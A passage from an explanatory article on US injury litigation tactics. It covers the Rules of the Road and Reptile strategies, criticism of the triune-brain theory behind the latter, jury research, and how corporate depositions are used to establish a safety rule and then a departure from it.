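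Criminal Legal News recommends raising the rules during jury selection only when jurors might be inclined to excuse the violation. The lawyer then gets them talking about safety rules in general and what would justify breaking one. Usually, the lawyer first presents the rules in the opening statement, showing them on a poster board or screen and explaining why each makes sense. In the slides' version for a police case, the lawyer tells jurors that they would know how to judge a drive from Minneapolis to St. Paul because they know what it means to cross a double yellow line, then says there are equally basic standards for seizing a suspect.

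The plaintiff's experts explain the rules when they testify. On cross-examination, the lawyer starts with the rules the defense witness is most likely to concede. Brown & James describe plaintiffs' lawyers putting the board in front of a driver or safety director and marking each rule as the witness accepts it. In closing, the lawyer displays the marked board next to the judge's instruction and argues that acting unreasonably means breaking these rules. The slides suggest telling jurors that nobody could have criticized the defendant if it had followed the rules.

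### Is there really no defense?

Friedman and Malone write that "there is no defense to the Rules of the Road approach" if the case has merit and the lawyer carries out the method properly. This claim is hard to disprove, because a lawyer who loses can always blame the case or the execution. Malone is more cautious in *Using The Rules of the Road™ Technique to Win Medical Malpractice Cases*, written with a contribution from Friedman. He says there that the approach cannot guarantee victory and that "clinical judgment" can be a powerful defense for a doctor who made the wrong diagnosis.

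One of Malone's own cases shows why. A doctor diagnosed a 42-year-old woman with flu when she had a bacterial infection, and she died. One of the rules at trial was that a doctor should test rather than guess. No doctor would argue for guessing, but doctors don't order every possible test for every patient with flu symptoms. The rule doesn't specify which symptoms call for which tests, so the plaintiff still had to show that this patient needed one. Malone argued that she had an unusual symptom, which a simple swab would have explained in time to save her. Much of the persuasive force came from that fact, and the rule gave jurors a simple way to describe it.

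Applying the bus stop rule also takes judgment. The National Center for Safe Routes to School's *Selecting School Bus Stop Locations* (2010), a federally funded guide that came out after the case, supports each side in part. It tells planners to minimize road crossings between a child's home and the stop and not to put efficiency ahead of safety, both of which help the girl. But it also recommends stops with plenty of room to wait away from the road, which supports the company's point about the shoulder. It recommends minimizing crossings between the stop and the bus too, which counts against Friedman's suggestion that the driver could have waved her across. His other suggestion, a pickup on her side, fits the guide best if there was a safe place to wait. The guide quotes a state official who says there is no perfect school bus stop, and it adds that planners have to balance ideal conditions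 against local roads, weather and terrain.

Juries in similar cases have been willing to consider such trade-offs. In *Fatality Case Depits Relationship of School Bus Stops to Student Security*, an expert who helped defend a bus contractor describes a crossing accident in which the alternative waiting area carried serious security risks. He says the jury took this into account when it assigned blame. As a defense witness, he had an interest in seeing it that way, but the case suggests that jurors don't always accept a simple rule about crossings once they hear what following it would have involved.

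Plaintiffs have a better chance when the rule leaves less to judgment. In California, a car hit six-year-old Isabella Sanchez as she crossed the street mid-block to reach her school bus. Her side relied on the bus company's own policies against such crossings and said that its drivers had never reported that children routinely crossed there, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. The jury awarded $36.1 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Girl struck by car as she walked to 'unsafe' school bus stop* (2017). Isabella had suffered a severe brain injury and needed constant care, so the size of the award is weak evidence of how persuasive the policies were.

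A lawyer can also weaken a good case with too many rules. Kuehn says that most jurors form an impression early and then look for facts to support it, but that some lawyers still expect each additional violation to improve their chances. A long list may hide the violation that matters and give the defense more to argue about. Brown & James offer eight sample rules for a truck driver in a rear-end collision, but these cover only three subjects: watching the road, driving at a safe speed at night, and not driving while tired. A lawyer who went through all eight would mostly repeat the same points.

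Friedman and Malone concede that the method can backfire in ordinary car cases, because jurors already feel able to judge a driver and may not need the lawyer's help. Their book's chapter on these cases has sections on excessive complication, loss of perspective and beating a dead horse. This is hard to reconcile with the introduction's claim that the technique can never hurt a plaintiff with a worthy case. Ball, by contrast, recommends the rules for cases of every size, down to minor collisions with soft-tissue injuries. In his foreword to Malone's book, he calls them fundamental to the Reptile strategy.

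## What does the reptile strategy add, and does it move jurors?

Friedman and Malone's rules help jurors see that a company did something wrong. David Ball and Don Keenan's Reptile strategy is meant to also give jurors a personal reason to care. In the delivery company's case, a skipped brake check injured one pedestrian. A lawyer using the strategy would talk about everyone else who crosses a road in that town and present a verdict against the company as a way to make them safer.

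In *Shadow Tort Law*, Abraham (2022) says that Ball and Keenan want jurors to feel anger at the defendant rather than sympathy for the plaintiff. Trial lawyers had been fighting over the strategy for more than a decade before Abraham, who teaches tort law, heard of it in an insurance webcast. Most of the tort scholars he asked had never heard of it.

### From one accident to a danger for everyone

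The lawyer starts with a rule so broad that a witness can hardly reject it. One of Abraham's examples is the deposition question "Do you agree that a company should never needlessly endanger the public?" A depot manager would sound callous saying no, but by saying yes he accepts a standard under which almost any avoidable danger looks like a violation. The rule is easy to accept because "needlessly" leaves open what counts as a need. The company may believe that cost or delay can justify a small risk, but the manager would then have to explain that to a jury after agreeing to something that sounds like the opposite.

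The broad rule doesn't identify what the company did wrong, so the lawyer adds narrower safety rules beneath it, which can come from the company's manual. According to Abraham, the lawyer typically tries to show that the defendant systematically violated a safety rule, often its own, and gets a witness to admit that safety comes first. In the van case, the narrower rule is that someone must check the brakes before a van leaves the depot. One blank line in the log proves only one violation, so the lawyer would also want several months of logs to check for others.

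Keenan has published seven requirements for wording these rules, which Plaintiff Trial Lawyer Tips' *Don Keenan's Advice About Reptile Rules* summarizes. Two of them overlap, so they come down to six points:

- The lawyer always puts the word "safety" in front of "rule", as in "Safety rule No. 1".
- The rule is short and simple.
- It is positive. Keenan prefers "drivers must be qualified" to "drivers must not be unqualified".
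- It states what conduct it prevents and then whom it protects, in that order.
- It protects the public or the whole community. Keenan calls this awakening the reptile.
- It ends with the same words as the other rules, so that the list has a rhythm.

Keenan's example is a rule that tractor-trailer drivers must be qualified, "so as to protect all in the community". Friedman and Malone could have ended the rule at "qualified". The added phrase requires nothing more of the company, and jurors would still need to learn what makes a driver qualified. But it brings the jurors into the case, because they are part of the community. Friedman and Malone would probably treat the phrase as a principle, the reason behind a rule. Keenan puts the reason inside the rule, so a witness who agrees to the rule also agrees to the reason.

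Ball and Keenan then tell lawyers to show that the defendant's "tentacles of danger" reach beyond the plaintiff and throughout the community. The lawyer concentrates on the worst harm that the conduct could foreseeably have caused, even if the plaintiff suffered much less. If the van had only broken the pedestrian's wrist, the lawyer would still ask the manager what happens when a van with bad brakes reaches a crowded crossing. Ball and Keenan add that a company must take more care over a rule when breaking it could do greater harm, which is close to ordinary negligence law. They also treat the company's defense as a danger, because a company that escapes responsibility shows others that they can do the same.

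In the final step, the lawyer connects the danger to money. Max Kennerly, a plaintiffs' lawyer writing in The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, quotes the book as saying that the lawyer's main goal is to expose "the immediate danger of the kind of thing the defendant did" and to persuade jurors that a fair award would make the community safer. This reason for awarding compensatory damages resembles the reason for punitive damages, although the lawyer may have no evidence of malice.

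Some people think about community safety without a lawyer's help. In a comment on the same discussion, a plaintiffs' lawyer described choosing a jury for a rear-end collision case. One prospective juror called the crash just an accident. Another replied that the driver could have hit anybody, "a child crossing the street, a mother pushing a stroller". The lawyer took this as proof that concern for community safety is natural. But the first person's reaction was natural too, and we can't tell from this story how many jurors a lawyer could move from one view to the other.

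### Is the second-safest choice always negligent?

Ball and Keenan also claim that, under the law, no prudent company exposes anyone to unnecessary danger, so "second-safest is always negligent". Defense lawyers say this replaces reasonable care with a much stricter standard.

A formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand shows the difference. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the injury times the size of the loss (B < PL). Suppose that checking a van's brakes takes $5 of a driver's time and lowers that day's chance of a crash by one in 100,000, and that a crash does $1 million of harm on average. The check prevents $10 of expected harm for $5, so a company that skips it is negligent. A second check at noon also costs $5 but finds few new faults, so it lowers the chance by only one in a million and prevents $1 of expected harm.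 Under Hand's formula the company can skip the second check, even though two checks a day would be safer than one.

Abraham doesn't think this settles the matter for the defense. Standard jury instructions refer to reasonable care or ordinary prudence and don't include the formula, so a jury could decide that, in some circumstances, a reasonable person would have put safety above everything else. He also defends plaintiffs' lawyers' argument that a driver who stops at a red light on 364 days and runs it on the 365th is negligent on that day. By the same reasoning, the delivery company can't excuse one missed check by pointing to a year of completed ones.

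The red-light argument is much easier to reconcile with negligence law than the slogan about the second-safest choice, because it holds the company to the same level of care every day, while the slogan raises that level. A lawyer who can show that the company broke its own rule may not need the slogan, because the company had already decided that the morning check was worth the cost.

### The golden rule argument

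In a golden rule argument, a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place. *"Reptile" under attack* (Stevens and Ehrlich, 2016) describes the version about damages, in which the lawyer asks how much money the jurors would want for the same injuries. Courts generally forbid this. One reason is that jurors who imagine suffering the injuries themselves may stop judging the case as outsiders. California's Supreme Court gives a simpler one, which is that how other people would feel in the plaintiff's position is irrelevant.

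A lawyer using the Reptile strategy usually asks jurors to think about who could get hurt next, rather than to imagine being the plaintiff, which is known as a Golden Rule argument. Some defense lawyers see little difference. Kathy Cochran, a defense lawyer quoted on a Houston law firm's blog (Bennett & Bennett, 2010), called the book behind the strategy "an attempt to resurrect Golden Rule arguments".

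Stevens and Ehrlich, who adapted their article from a brief supporting the plaintiffs' side in a California case, say this confuses two requests. Jurors in a negligence case use their community's expectations to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Stevens and Ehrlich cite an 1873 case about a child hurt on a railroad turntable, in which the U.S. Supreme Court praised juries for combining the experience of merchants, mechanics, farmers and laborers. They also point out that California courts consider the prevention of future harm when deciding whether a defendant owes a duty of care. In their view, deciding what safety to expect from a company is part of the jurors' job, so a lawyer may ask them to do it.

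Scholars have argued for decades that tort law expresses the conscience of the community and deters dangerous conduct, and Abraham finds it ironic that some judges forbid lawyers to mention these purposes to the jury. He adds that this isn't a contradiction, because verdicts could deter carelessness even if jurors thought only about the case in front of them.

Whether the strategy evades the ban depends on what the ban is for. If courts only want to stop lawyers from asking jurors to imagine being the plaintiff, most Reptile arguments comply. If courts want jurors to have no personal stake in the result, an appeal to the jurors' own safety is harder to defend. Stevens and Ehrlich accept that a lawyer may not appeal to jurors' interests as taxpayers, and it isn't obvious why jurors' safety is a more proper interest than their tax bills. They could answer that negligence law exists to protect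 people from injury, not from taxes, but that answer supports appeals to everyone's safety better than appeals to the jurors' own.

The wording therefore matters. Keenan's phrase about protecting all in the community refers to nobody in particular. Randi McGinn, a New Mexico trial lawyer who also wrote for The Jury Expert, recommends a story in which jurors can imagine themselves or their relatives in the same "zone of danger" as the injured person. That comes much closer to a golden rule argument, as does any suggestion that jurors should increase the award to protect themselves. Stevens and Ehrlich warn lawyers not to ask for an inflated award. Judges have disagreed about what counts as a golden rule argument.

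### The brain theory and its critics

Ball and Keenan named their strategy after a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed from 1952 on. In his theory, the human brain has three parts from different stages of evolution. The reptilian part handles instinctive behavior such as aggression and defending territory. The limbic system, which MacLean traced to early mammals, handles emotion. The cortex, the newest part, handles language and reasoning. He compared them to three connected computers, each with its own intelligence and memory.

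The book tells lawyers to get the juror's brain "out of fritter mode and into survival mode". It says the reptilian part of the brain takes control when it detects even a small threat to survival, and drives the juror to protect himself and the community, which he can do by finding for the plaintiff. In another article in The Jury Expert, from July 2010, Holmquist writes that Ball and Keenan also think jurors arrive in court seeing the plaintiff's lawyer as the threat. They believe it is too late to answer that with logic or emotion, so the lawyer has to show that the defendant is more dangerous.

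MacLean's theory is wrong about how brains evolved, so jurors have no separate reptile brain for a lawyer to appeal to. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that reptiles and mammals have corresponding brain structures that differ in size and proportion, and that evolution didn't stack new regions on top of an old reptile brain. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* adds that the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian part, already existed in the earliest jawed fish. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) calls the three-part model outdated and inaccurate.

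The best-known criticism from within the trial business made a similar mistake. In *Atticus Finch Would Not Approve*, Allen, Schwartz and Wyzga (2010) objected that reptiles can't feel fear because fear comes from the limbic system, which they said only mammals have. That last claim is itself part of MacLean's theory. Holmquist also accepted the three-part brain and complained only that Ball and Keenan had ignored two of the parts.

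Allen and her colleagues also raised practical objections that don't depend on anatomy. They wrote that frightened people may fight, flee or freeze, and a lawyer can't choose which. A scared juror might just stop listening. Mark Bennett, a criminal defense lawyer who replied to them, thought this was their weakest point, because jurors at the end of a trial can only decide for one side or the other. That holds for liability, but jurors who find for the plaintiff can still award very little. Bennett gave more weight to their warning that jurors resent manipulation if they notice it. He added that fear evolved for dangers that last minutes, such as a snake on a path, while a trial can last for weeks.

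Some people on both sides answered that the strategy doesn't rely on fear. Sonia Perez Chaisson, a plaintiffs' lawyer, said it leads with justice and the community's well-being. The defense consultant Kanasky argues that Ball and Keenan sell danger, which is a stimulus, while fear is an emotion that may follow it. His reading is fair, because their book tells lawyers to expose dangerous conduct, not to terrify anyone. But it doesn't answer the objections to the brain theory, because he still says that people detect danger in a reptile brain.

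In what may be the best point in the exchange, Ken Broda-Bahm commented below the article that jurors have to understand a lawyer's words before they can react to them, so an argument about danger can't bypass their reasoning. Fear can also be rational, since people have some reason to be afraid of a company that can hurt them and get away with it. On this view, a Reptile argument is an ordinary argument that the defendant's conduct is dangerous, which jurors can accept or reject.

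The Jury Expert printed responses from four trial lawyers but none from Ball or Keenan. One commenter had emailed Ball about a Georgia case in which the defense read aloud from the book. By the commenter's account, Ball wasn't bothered and answered to the effect of "who cares, it sells books!", which doesn't address the science. Chaisson said that she and other users of the strategy didn't care about brain anatomy, only about whether the Reptile works. Kennerly thought most of the book's advice would have been just as useful, and less controversial, without the reptile.

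*The Trial Lawyer and the Reptilian Brain* (Sirico, 2017) challenges both the theory behind the reptile strategy and its goal of getting jurors to act on instinct instead of reflection. The first criticism partly weakens the second, because if the theory is false, mentioning danger won't stop jurors from reflecting. A lawyer who tries the strategy may still distract jurors with harms that never happened, but judges already deal with that problem under the rules on relevance and unfair prejudice.

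### What moves jurors?

The reptile strategy could work for reasons other than the one its inventors give, which is that it triggers a primitive part of jurors' brains. Jurors might respond to a broken safety rule because it helps them understand the case, because they expect companies to keep their promises, or because they dislike seeing a company put money ahead of safety.

Psychologists have studied the first possibility for decades. Gildin (2026), in *Neuro-Advocacy*, reviews research showing that jurors build a story while they listen and choose the verdict that fits it best, instead of storing up evidence and then weighing it against each legal element, as judges tell them to. In a study by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, 26 volunteers watched a reenactment of a murder trial. In interviews afterward, only 55% of their references to evidence were to testimony they had heard. The other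 45% were to things they had inferred, such as a person's goals or state of mind.

Pennington and Hastie found that jurors judge a story by how much of the evidence it covers and how coherent it is, including whether it matches their experience of the world. They trust it less if another story explains the evidence equally well. The brake-check rule could help a plaintiff on each of these points. It accounts for the blank line in the log, and jurors who know what rushed mornings are like can easily think of a reason the line was left blank. An email telling drivers to skip the check would make it harder for the company to offer a competing story.

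It is less clear that the rest of the community belongs in the story. Gildin advises lawyers to tell one person's story, with a single plot, a motive and something human at stake. Ball and Keenan draw attention from the plaintiff to people who were never hurt. Their supporters reply that a lawyer can do both, and that Ball has long taught storytelling. Gildin's advice goes beyond the experiments too, because a finding that jurors think in stories doesn't show that his kind of story wins more cases. He also trains trial lawyers and co-founded a company called Trial Story.

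In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) tested how ordinary people decide whether conduct is reasonable. In the first two of four experiments, he compared an empirical standard, based on what other people do, with an economic one, based on whether a precaution is worth its cost, as in Hand's formula. In all four experiments, participants' judgments depended on information about how others behaved, but not on whether the precaution was cost-justified. In the last two, he asked whether people have in mind what others typically do or something more aspirational. He found support for both, perhaps depending on the situation.

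These results help plaintiffs because, if jurors don't do Hand's calculation, a company gains little by proving that a precaution wasn't worth the money. But the results also suggest a defense. The delivery company could show that most of its competitors check their brakes once a week. On Jaeger's findings, that evidence may influence jurors more than a statement that safety always comes first. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore has good reason to find out what the competitors do before relying on the company's manual alone.

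Jaeger also describes earlier experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which lay people considered hypothetical injury cases. They often awarded punitive damages against companies that had explicitly compared the cost of a safety measure with its benefits. Judges gave more economically rational answers to similar questions, though substantial minorities did not. A company that carefully did the cost-benefit analysis recommended by economic theorists of law could therefore look worse to jurors than one that hadn't considered the trade-off. This may be why a witness gets into trouble by agreeing that safety comes first and then explaining that checks cost money. Jurors may react badly to the trade-off even if the lawyer never mentions their families.

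Holmquist's article makes a related argument from experience. People break rules all the time without serious consequences, she writes, and rules on their own can bore jurors or remind them of their own lapses. In her example, a manufacturer complies with federal regulations but doesn't take a step that would protect one person in 100 million. Jurors might accept that nobody can prevent every conceivable danger, but she expects them to react differently if they learn that the manufacturer knew about the danger and ignored it to increase profits. If she is right, the email telling drivers to skip the check would help the plaintiff more than any number of references to the public.

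*Lemmings or Lions*, a 2018 study by John Campbell at the University of Denver, gives some reason to doubt that framing matters as much as trial lawyers think. Campbell tested what he calls belief mirroring, which means presenting a case in terms that match a juror's own values. For example, a lawyer might describe a suit as standing up to corporate greed for jurors who worry about it, or use conservative language for conservatives. In a fully randomized experiment, belief mirroring didn't make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable. Jurors of every political orientation, age, race, education level and gender decided on the facts, and Campbell advises lawyers to spend most of their time developing those.

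The Reptile strategy appeals to a wish for safety that Ball and Keenan assume almost everyone shares, whereas belief mirroring matches the message to each juror's politics. Campbell's results are also about liability, and a frame that doesn't change who wins might still change how much the jury awards. Even so, a lawyer who tells jurors that their verdict will protect the community is reframing the same facts, and Campbell's results suggest that jurors are less easily swayed than Ball and Keenan imply.

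None of these experiments tested the Reptile strategy itself. In October 2022, Abraham found no reliable evidence either way on whether it increases plaintiffs' success at any stage of a case. Allen and her colleagues had complained in 2010 that the only evidence was anecdotal. Neither Jaeger nor Campbell set out to compare a company that broke its own policy with one that had no policy, the comparison that matters most for internal safety rules.

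A good test would need both comparisons. Researchers could give mock jurors the same van accident and randomly vary whether the company had no rule about brake checks, followed its rule or broke it. They could also vary whether the plaintiff's lawyer talked only about the pedestrian or about everyone in town. They would then compare verdicts, awards and how angry the jurors felt. If breaking the rule raised awards whichever way the lawyer argued, the company's own rule would explain the increase, and Friedman and Malone's method would be enough. If awards rose only when the lawyer talked about the town, Ball and Keenan's method would have added something.

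Interviewing real jurors after a trial is a poor substitute for an experiment. Chao, Robertson and Yokum, who study mock juries, warn that people often can't identify what influenced them and may deny the influence even when shown the experimental data. They cite a study in which about 1,000 mock jurors decided the same medical malpractice case. A juror who says the safety rule decided the case may be right, or the plaintiff's injuries may have mattered more.

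### Why large verdicts don't show that the strategy works

Without experiments to cite, both sides have relied on total settlements and verdicts. Claims Journal (2016) reported that Ball and Keenan claimed $6 billion from the strategy on their website. By 2020, the defense lawyer Robert Tyson had put the figure at more than $8 billion in a book. Abraham checked Tyson's citation and found a web address that led to no site. Both sides have reason to make the strategy sound dangerous, since Ball and Keenan had books and seminars to sell and defense lawyers like Tyson advise companies on how to beat it.

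Even an accurate total would show very little, because it leaves out the losses. Suppose 200 lawyers use the strategy in serious injury cases and 20 of them win more than $10 million. A seminar brochure could list those 20 wins whether or not the strategy helped. If 20 out of 200 similar lawyers who don't use it also win that much, the strategy made no difference, and if 30 of them do, it may have hurt.

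The cases also differ in ways that affect the award. Lawyers who pay for advanced training may be better lawyers or have stronger cases, and they may save their most elaborate preparation for clients with catastrophic injuries. Isabella Sanchez's award, for example, may have depended more on her injuries than on the bus company's policies. A total may also include money that the plaintiff never received, such as most of Sherrie Ace's punitive damages, which she lost after the verdict.

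Defense lawyers and insurers make the same mistake when they blame the strategy for what they call nuclear verdicts, usually those above $10 million. Abraham cites a 2021 trucking article that attributed several such verdicts at least partly to the Reptile, but he treats this as speculation. Reports of a 2025 rise in very large verdicts can't show a connection either. The book came out in 2009, so anyone who credits it with the rise has to explain why the effect took 16 years.

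Several other things can push the count up. More verdicts pass a fixed threshold as prices rise. If medical costs and wages go up by 5%, a case that produced a $9.6 million award one year would produce $10.08 million the next, which is enough to pass a $10 million threshold. More trials would also produce more large verdicts even if juries hadn't changed, so the count needs to be compared with the number of trials. If the total is measured in dollars instead of verdicts, one enormous award can account for much of the increase.

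Settlements also make it harder to tell from verdicts whether jurors have changed, because juries decide so few cases. If insurers settle more of the weak claims, the cases left for trial will be worse for defendants on average, and the typical verdict will rise even if jurors are the same as before. Verdicts would also rise if insurers refused reasonable offers in cases with terrible injuries, because more of those cases would reach juries.

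Abraham still suspects that the strategy has some effect, because he found hundreds of articles by practicing lawyers about how to use it or stop it. "Where there's this much smoke, there must be at least some fire", he writes. FDCC's *Limiting Reptile Arguments, By Appeal And Otherwise* (2017) calls the book's premise pseudo-scientific but still advises lawyers on how to limit the arguments. Derr's *Recognizing and Defeating the Reptile* (2016) is a step-by-step guide for the defense. By July 2022, a used copy of the book cost $1,232, and Abraham waited seven weeks to borrow one from a library.

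This shows that lawyers and potential defendants take the strategy seriously, but not that it sways jurors. Lawyers' beliefs still affect settlements, though. If the delivery company's insurer thinks the manager's testimony about safety will enrage a jury, it may offer more money to avoid a trial. The Reptile strategy could then get the pedestrian a better settlement even if it would not have changed any juror's mind.

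## How does a deposition get a company witness to affirm a rule and admit a departure?

The testimony that most worries an insurer often comes from a deposition of the company itself. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can name a company as the witness and list the subjects to cover. The company must then choose one or more people to testify for it about information "known or reasonably available to the organization" (Supreme Court of the United States, *Proposed Amendment to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, 2020, which took effect that December). Every state has a similar rule, according to Henson (2021) in *Subtle Differences, Same Result*.

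The rule dates from 1970. Its drafters wanted to stop what they called "bandying", in which a lawyer questioned one manager after another and each said that somebody else had the answer.

The plaintiff has to describe the topics with "reasonable particularity". "Safety" would be too broad for the delivery company to prepare for, but "the purpose and enforcement of the morning brake check" would probably be specific enough. Rule 30(b)(6) doesn't limit the number of topics. In *7 Reasons Insurance Defense Lawyers Hate 30(b)(6) Depositions in Trucking Cases*, the Georgia plaintiffs' lawyer Ken Shigley cites cases in which judges accepted lists of 35, 47 and 55 topics. He warns colleagues not to write "including but not limited to", because the company can object that it can't prepare for an open-ended list.

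Since the 2020 amendment, the two sides in a federal case have had to confer in good faith about the deposition topics. An earlier draft would also have made them discuss who would testify. The rules committee received about 1,780 written comments and dropped that part after strong opposition, much of it from people who said that the choice of witness belongs to the company (Bates, 2019, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*). States differ on who testifies. Henson writes that California requires the company to send the person "most qualified" to testify, and that New York lets the plaintiff ask for a particular person.

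### The representative, the employee and the chief executive

Suppose the lawyer in the van case deposes the driver. The driver testifies from memory and can truthfully say they don't know why the company requires brake checks. If the driver calls the check a waste of time, the company can reply that this is only one employee's opinion.

A corporate representative answers for the company and need not have seen any of the events. The lawyer can ask about facts and about the company's positions, its beliefs and its reading of its own documents. The questions often name the company. JD Supra reproduces questions to a carmaker's representative that begin "Does [the defendant] agree", where a lawyer would ask an engineer "Do you agree". The lawyer should also include the company's safety rules and the reasons for them in the list of deposition topics. Otherwise the company can argue that an answer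 about them was only the witness's personal view.

The same person can testify both as a company's representative and as an individual. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2013), a company's head of accounting and a part owner had each given two depositions, one in each role.

Chief executives are harder to question. Many courts apply the apex doctrine, which protects people at the top of large organizations from depositions about matters they had little to do with. In a 1992 case involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, a California appeals court held that a plaintiff who couldn't show that the company's president knew anything about the dispute had to try less intrusive methods first, such as deposing the company through a representative. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 1995, under which a plaintiff can depose an executive by showing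 that the executive has unique or superior personal knowledge. A chief executive who had personally rejected a recall would therefore have much less protection than one who had only signed the annual report.

### Why can't the representative just say "I don't know"?

The company has to prepare its witness even if the manager who wrote the brake-check rule has left, by looking through the files and, if necessary, talking to former employees. It can't refuse by saying that the manual "speaks for itself."

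Magistrate Judge Jonathan Goodman collected these duties into a list of 39 principles in *QBE Insurance Corporation v. Jorda Enterprises Inc.* (2012). QBE had paid about $3 million for water damage at a Florida condominium and was suing Jorda, a plumbing subcontractor, to recover the money. Jorda listed 47 topics for the deposition, and QBE sent one claims representative. He testified for about six hours but couldn't answer any questions on the 35 topics about electronic records or on several of the other 12. He had read only a small portion of the documents available to QBE. QBE promised a second witness but never produced one.

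Goodman barred QBE from offering trial testimony on the subjects that its witness couldn't or wouldn't address. The bar also covered subjects on which only the condominium association had the facts, even though QBE could not make the association cooperate. He said it would be unfair for QBE to take a position at trial that Jorda never had a chance to explore beforehand, and that the bar was not a punishment.

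On this approach, a company may be held to its representative's answer of "I don't know." If the delivery company's representative says that the company doesn't know why the line in the log was blank, a judge might bar a mechanic from testifying at trial that he checked the brakes and forgot to sign. But Goodman wrote that a company doesn't have to produce a perfect witness or supply information that it can't reasonably get. A company doesn't breach its duty just because its witness forgets the date of one training session.

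A court can also make a party pay for sending a witness who knows nothing. In *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Southern Union Company, Inc.* (1993), a lawyer flew from Washington to Dallas to question two witnesses sent by a government agency, and neither knew anything about any of the ten topics. The agency had documents showing that a third man, Howard Jones, did know, and Jones remembered when he saw a document he had signed. Chief Judge Politz called the first two depositions "no appearance at all" and upheld an award of fees and costs. In 2025 the same court, the Fifth Circuit, affirmed $31,836.70 in attorney fees because a sales representative couldn't answer questions about the purchase of a house, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Affirms Discovery Sanctions For Uninformed Deposition Witness*.

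### How far do the answers bind the company?

Judges often call a representative's answers "binding," which can mean two things. A judicial admission settles a fact, so the jury doesn't decide it. An evidentiary admission goes to the jury with the rest of the evidence, and the company can try to explain it. Most courts treat a representative's answers as evidentiary admissions.

According to the law firm Skadden (2013), some stricter courts won't let a company submit a written statement that contradicts its representative's testimony if the company could have known the information at the time of the deposition or has no other explanation for the change. Severson, another firm, summarizes a more lenient 2018 Ninth Circuit decision. A lawyer had asked leading questions about snippets of a letter, and the court let the company add testimony about the entire letter. The court also said that a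 company generally can't avoid summary judgment just by contradicting its own representative.

This matters for the safety questions because most of them are leading and many leave out context. The company may be able to explain an answer to the jury later, but the plaintiff can still play the original. The company usually has a better chance of repairing a bad answer than of replacing "I don't know", because a bad answer at least lets the plaintiff learn the company's position and prepare for it.

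### Documents to get first

The lawyer needs the company's documents before the deposition, because the questions depend on the exact words of the rule and the exact dates of what happened. The slides from Criminal Legal News suggest asking for personnel manuals, internal descriptions of how the company does its work, and any books or publications the company trained with or uses for reference, as well as the policy and training manuals. The lawyer should also ask for the version of each manual that was in force on the day of the accident, since a witness can dismiss a later version as irrelevant.

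The plaintiff can attach a document request to the deposition notice. Shigley prefers to depose the company's records custodian first, at or near the company's offices. He says lawyers get much more there than from files that a clerk and a defense lawyer have already sifted. He writes that lawyers call the two depositions together the "Death Star deposition".

A request for every policy, rule, procedure and standard also warns the company. In *Personalizing the Corporate Client*, Naar, Sastre and colleagues, who advise companies, tell them to treat such a request as a sign that safety questions are coming. A narrower request reveals less but may miss the rule the plaintiff needs.

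### The order of the questions

*The Reptile Brain Strategy* (Marinakis, 2019), a course for defense lawyers, gives a short sequence of questions for a product recall case. The lawyer first asks whether it would be wrong to endanger customers needlessly, whether an unnecessary risk is dangerous, and whether a dangerous product should be recalled. The lawyer then asks what could happen if a defective product isn't recalled, and whether people could die. The witness then has to agree that failing to recall a product after learning of a "potential safety defect" endangers lives. Finally, the lawyer asks the witness to confirm that the company did not "immediately" recall the product after complaints of such a defect.

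The sequence sounds damning even though its description of the product shifts from dangerous to defective to possibly defective. The word "immediately" appears only at the end, so the witness never agreed that the company had to act at once. A company that spent two weeks checking whether the complaints were true hasn't departed from anything in the earlier answers.

An internal safety rule can close this gap, because it can supply a deadline the company chose. The example below is invented, but it adapts published questions from Marinakis, Naar and colleagues, and JD Supra. A carmaker's written procedure requires its engineers to send any report of sudden brake loss to a safety committee within five working days. A dealer sent the company such a report on Monday, March 3. On May 20, the plaintiff's brakes failed in a car of the same model, and she was badly hurt. The committee received the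 dealer's report on June 9.

1. Does the company agree that a carmaker should not needlessly expose drivers to danger?
2. Does it agree that a carmaker should look into reports that its brakes have failed?
3. Why is it important to do that quickly?
4. If one car has a brake defect, could other cars of the same model have it too?
5. Is this document the company's procedure for handling those reports?
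6. Does it require engineers to send any report of sudden brake loss to the safety committee within five working days?
7. Why does that rule exist?
8. Was the rule in force throughout March, April and May?
9. What can happen if a report never reaches the committee?
10. Could somebody die?
11. Did the company receive this dealer's report on March 3?
12. Is it a report of sudden brake loss?
13. Did the committee first receive it on June 9?
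14. So the company did not follow its procedure for this report, did it?
15. And the plaintiff's brakes failed on May 20, before the committee had seen the report?

The first two questions establish common ground with the jurors. After agreeing to them, the witness will find it harder to dismiss the procedure as paperwork, though they prove almost nothing about this company. The next two establish why it is important to act quickly, since a defect in one car may be present in thousands.

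In questions 5 to 8, the lawyer gets the company to accept the document, its meaning and its dates, so the witness can no longer say that the procedure was a draft, that it applied only to confirmed defects, or that the company had suspended it that spring. The lawyer asks what could happen, and whether somebody could die, to show that the company could foresee the harm. A lawyer using the Reptile strategy would spend longer on this and ask about the danger to everyone else on the road.

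The lawyer then goes through the facts one date at a time, using documents the company can't easily dispute. By question 14, the witness has accepted the rule and the dates, so denying the departure would mean taking back an earlier answer.

If the lawyer asked about June 9 first, the witness could describe the five days as a target for routine reports and then define the rule to fit that excuse. Naar and colleagues describe a trucking case in which the lawyer also establishes the rule first. The witness agrees that drivers need training to protect the community, that the company trains all of them, that it strictly requires every course, and that it would never put an untrained driver on the highway. The lawyer then asks about a course that this driver never completed, and the witness answers only "Um . . ."

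The deposition notice lists the topics, so a prepared company representative can see where the questions lead. The order of the questions still helps the plaintiff, because jurors who watch the recording will hear what the rule is for before they hear why nobody followed it.

Even with the fifteen answers, the plaintiff still has to show that the committee would have acted in time if it had received the report by March 10, ten weeks before the crash. If the committee warned owners two days after it finally saw the report, that would suggest an earlier report would have led to an earlier warning. But the company would probably object under Rule 407, which limits the use of safety measures taken after an accident. A safer approach is to ask what the committee has the power to do and how quickly it acted on similar reports in earlier years.

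### Why ask "Why does this rule exist?"

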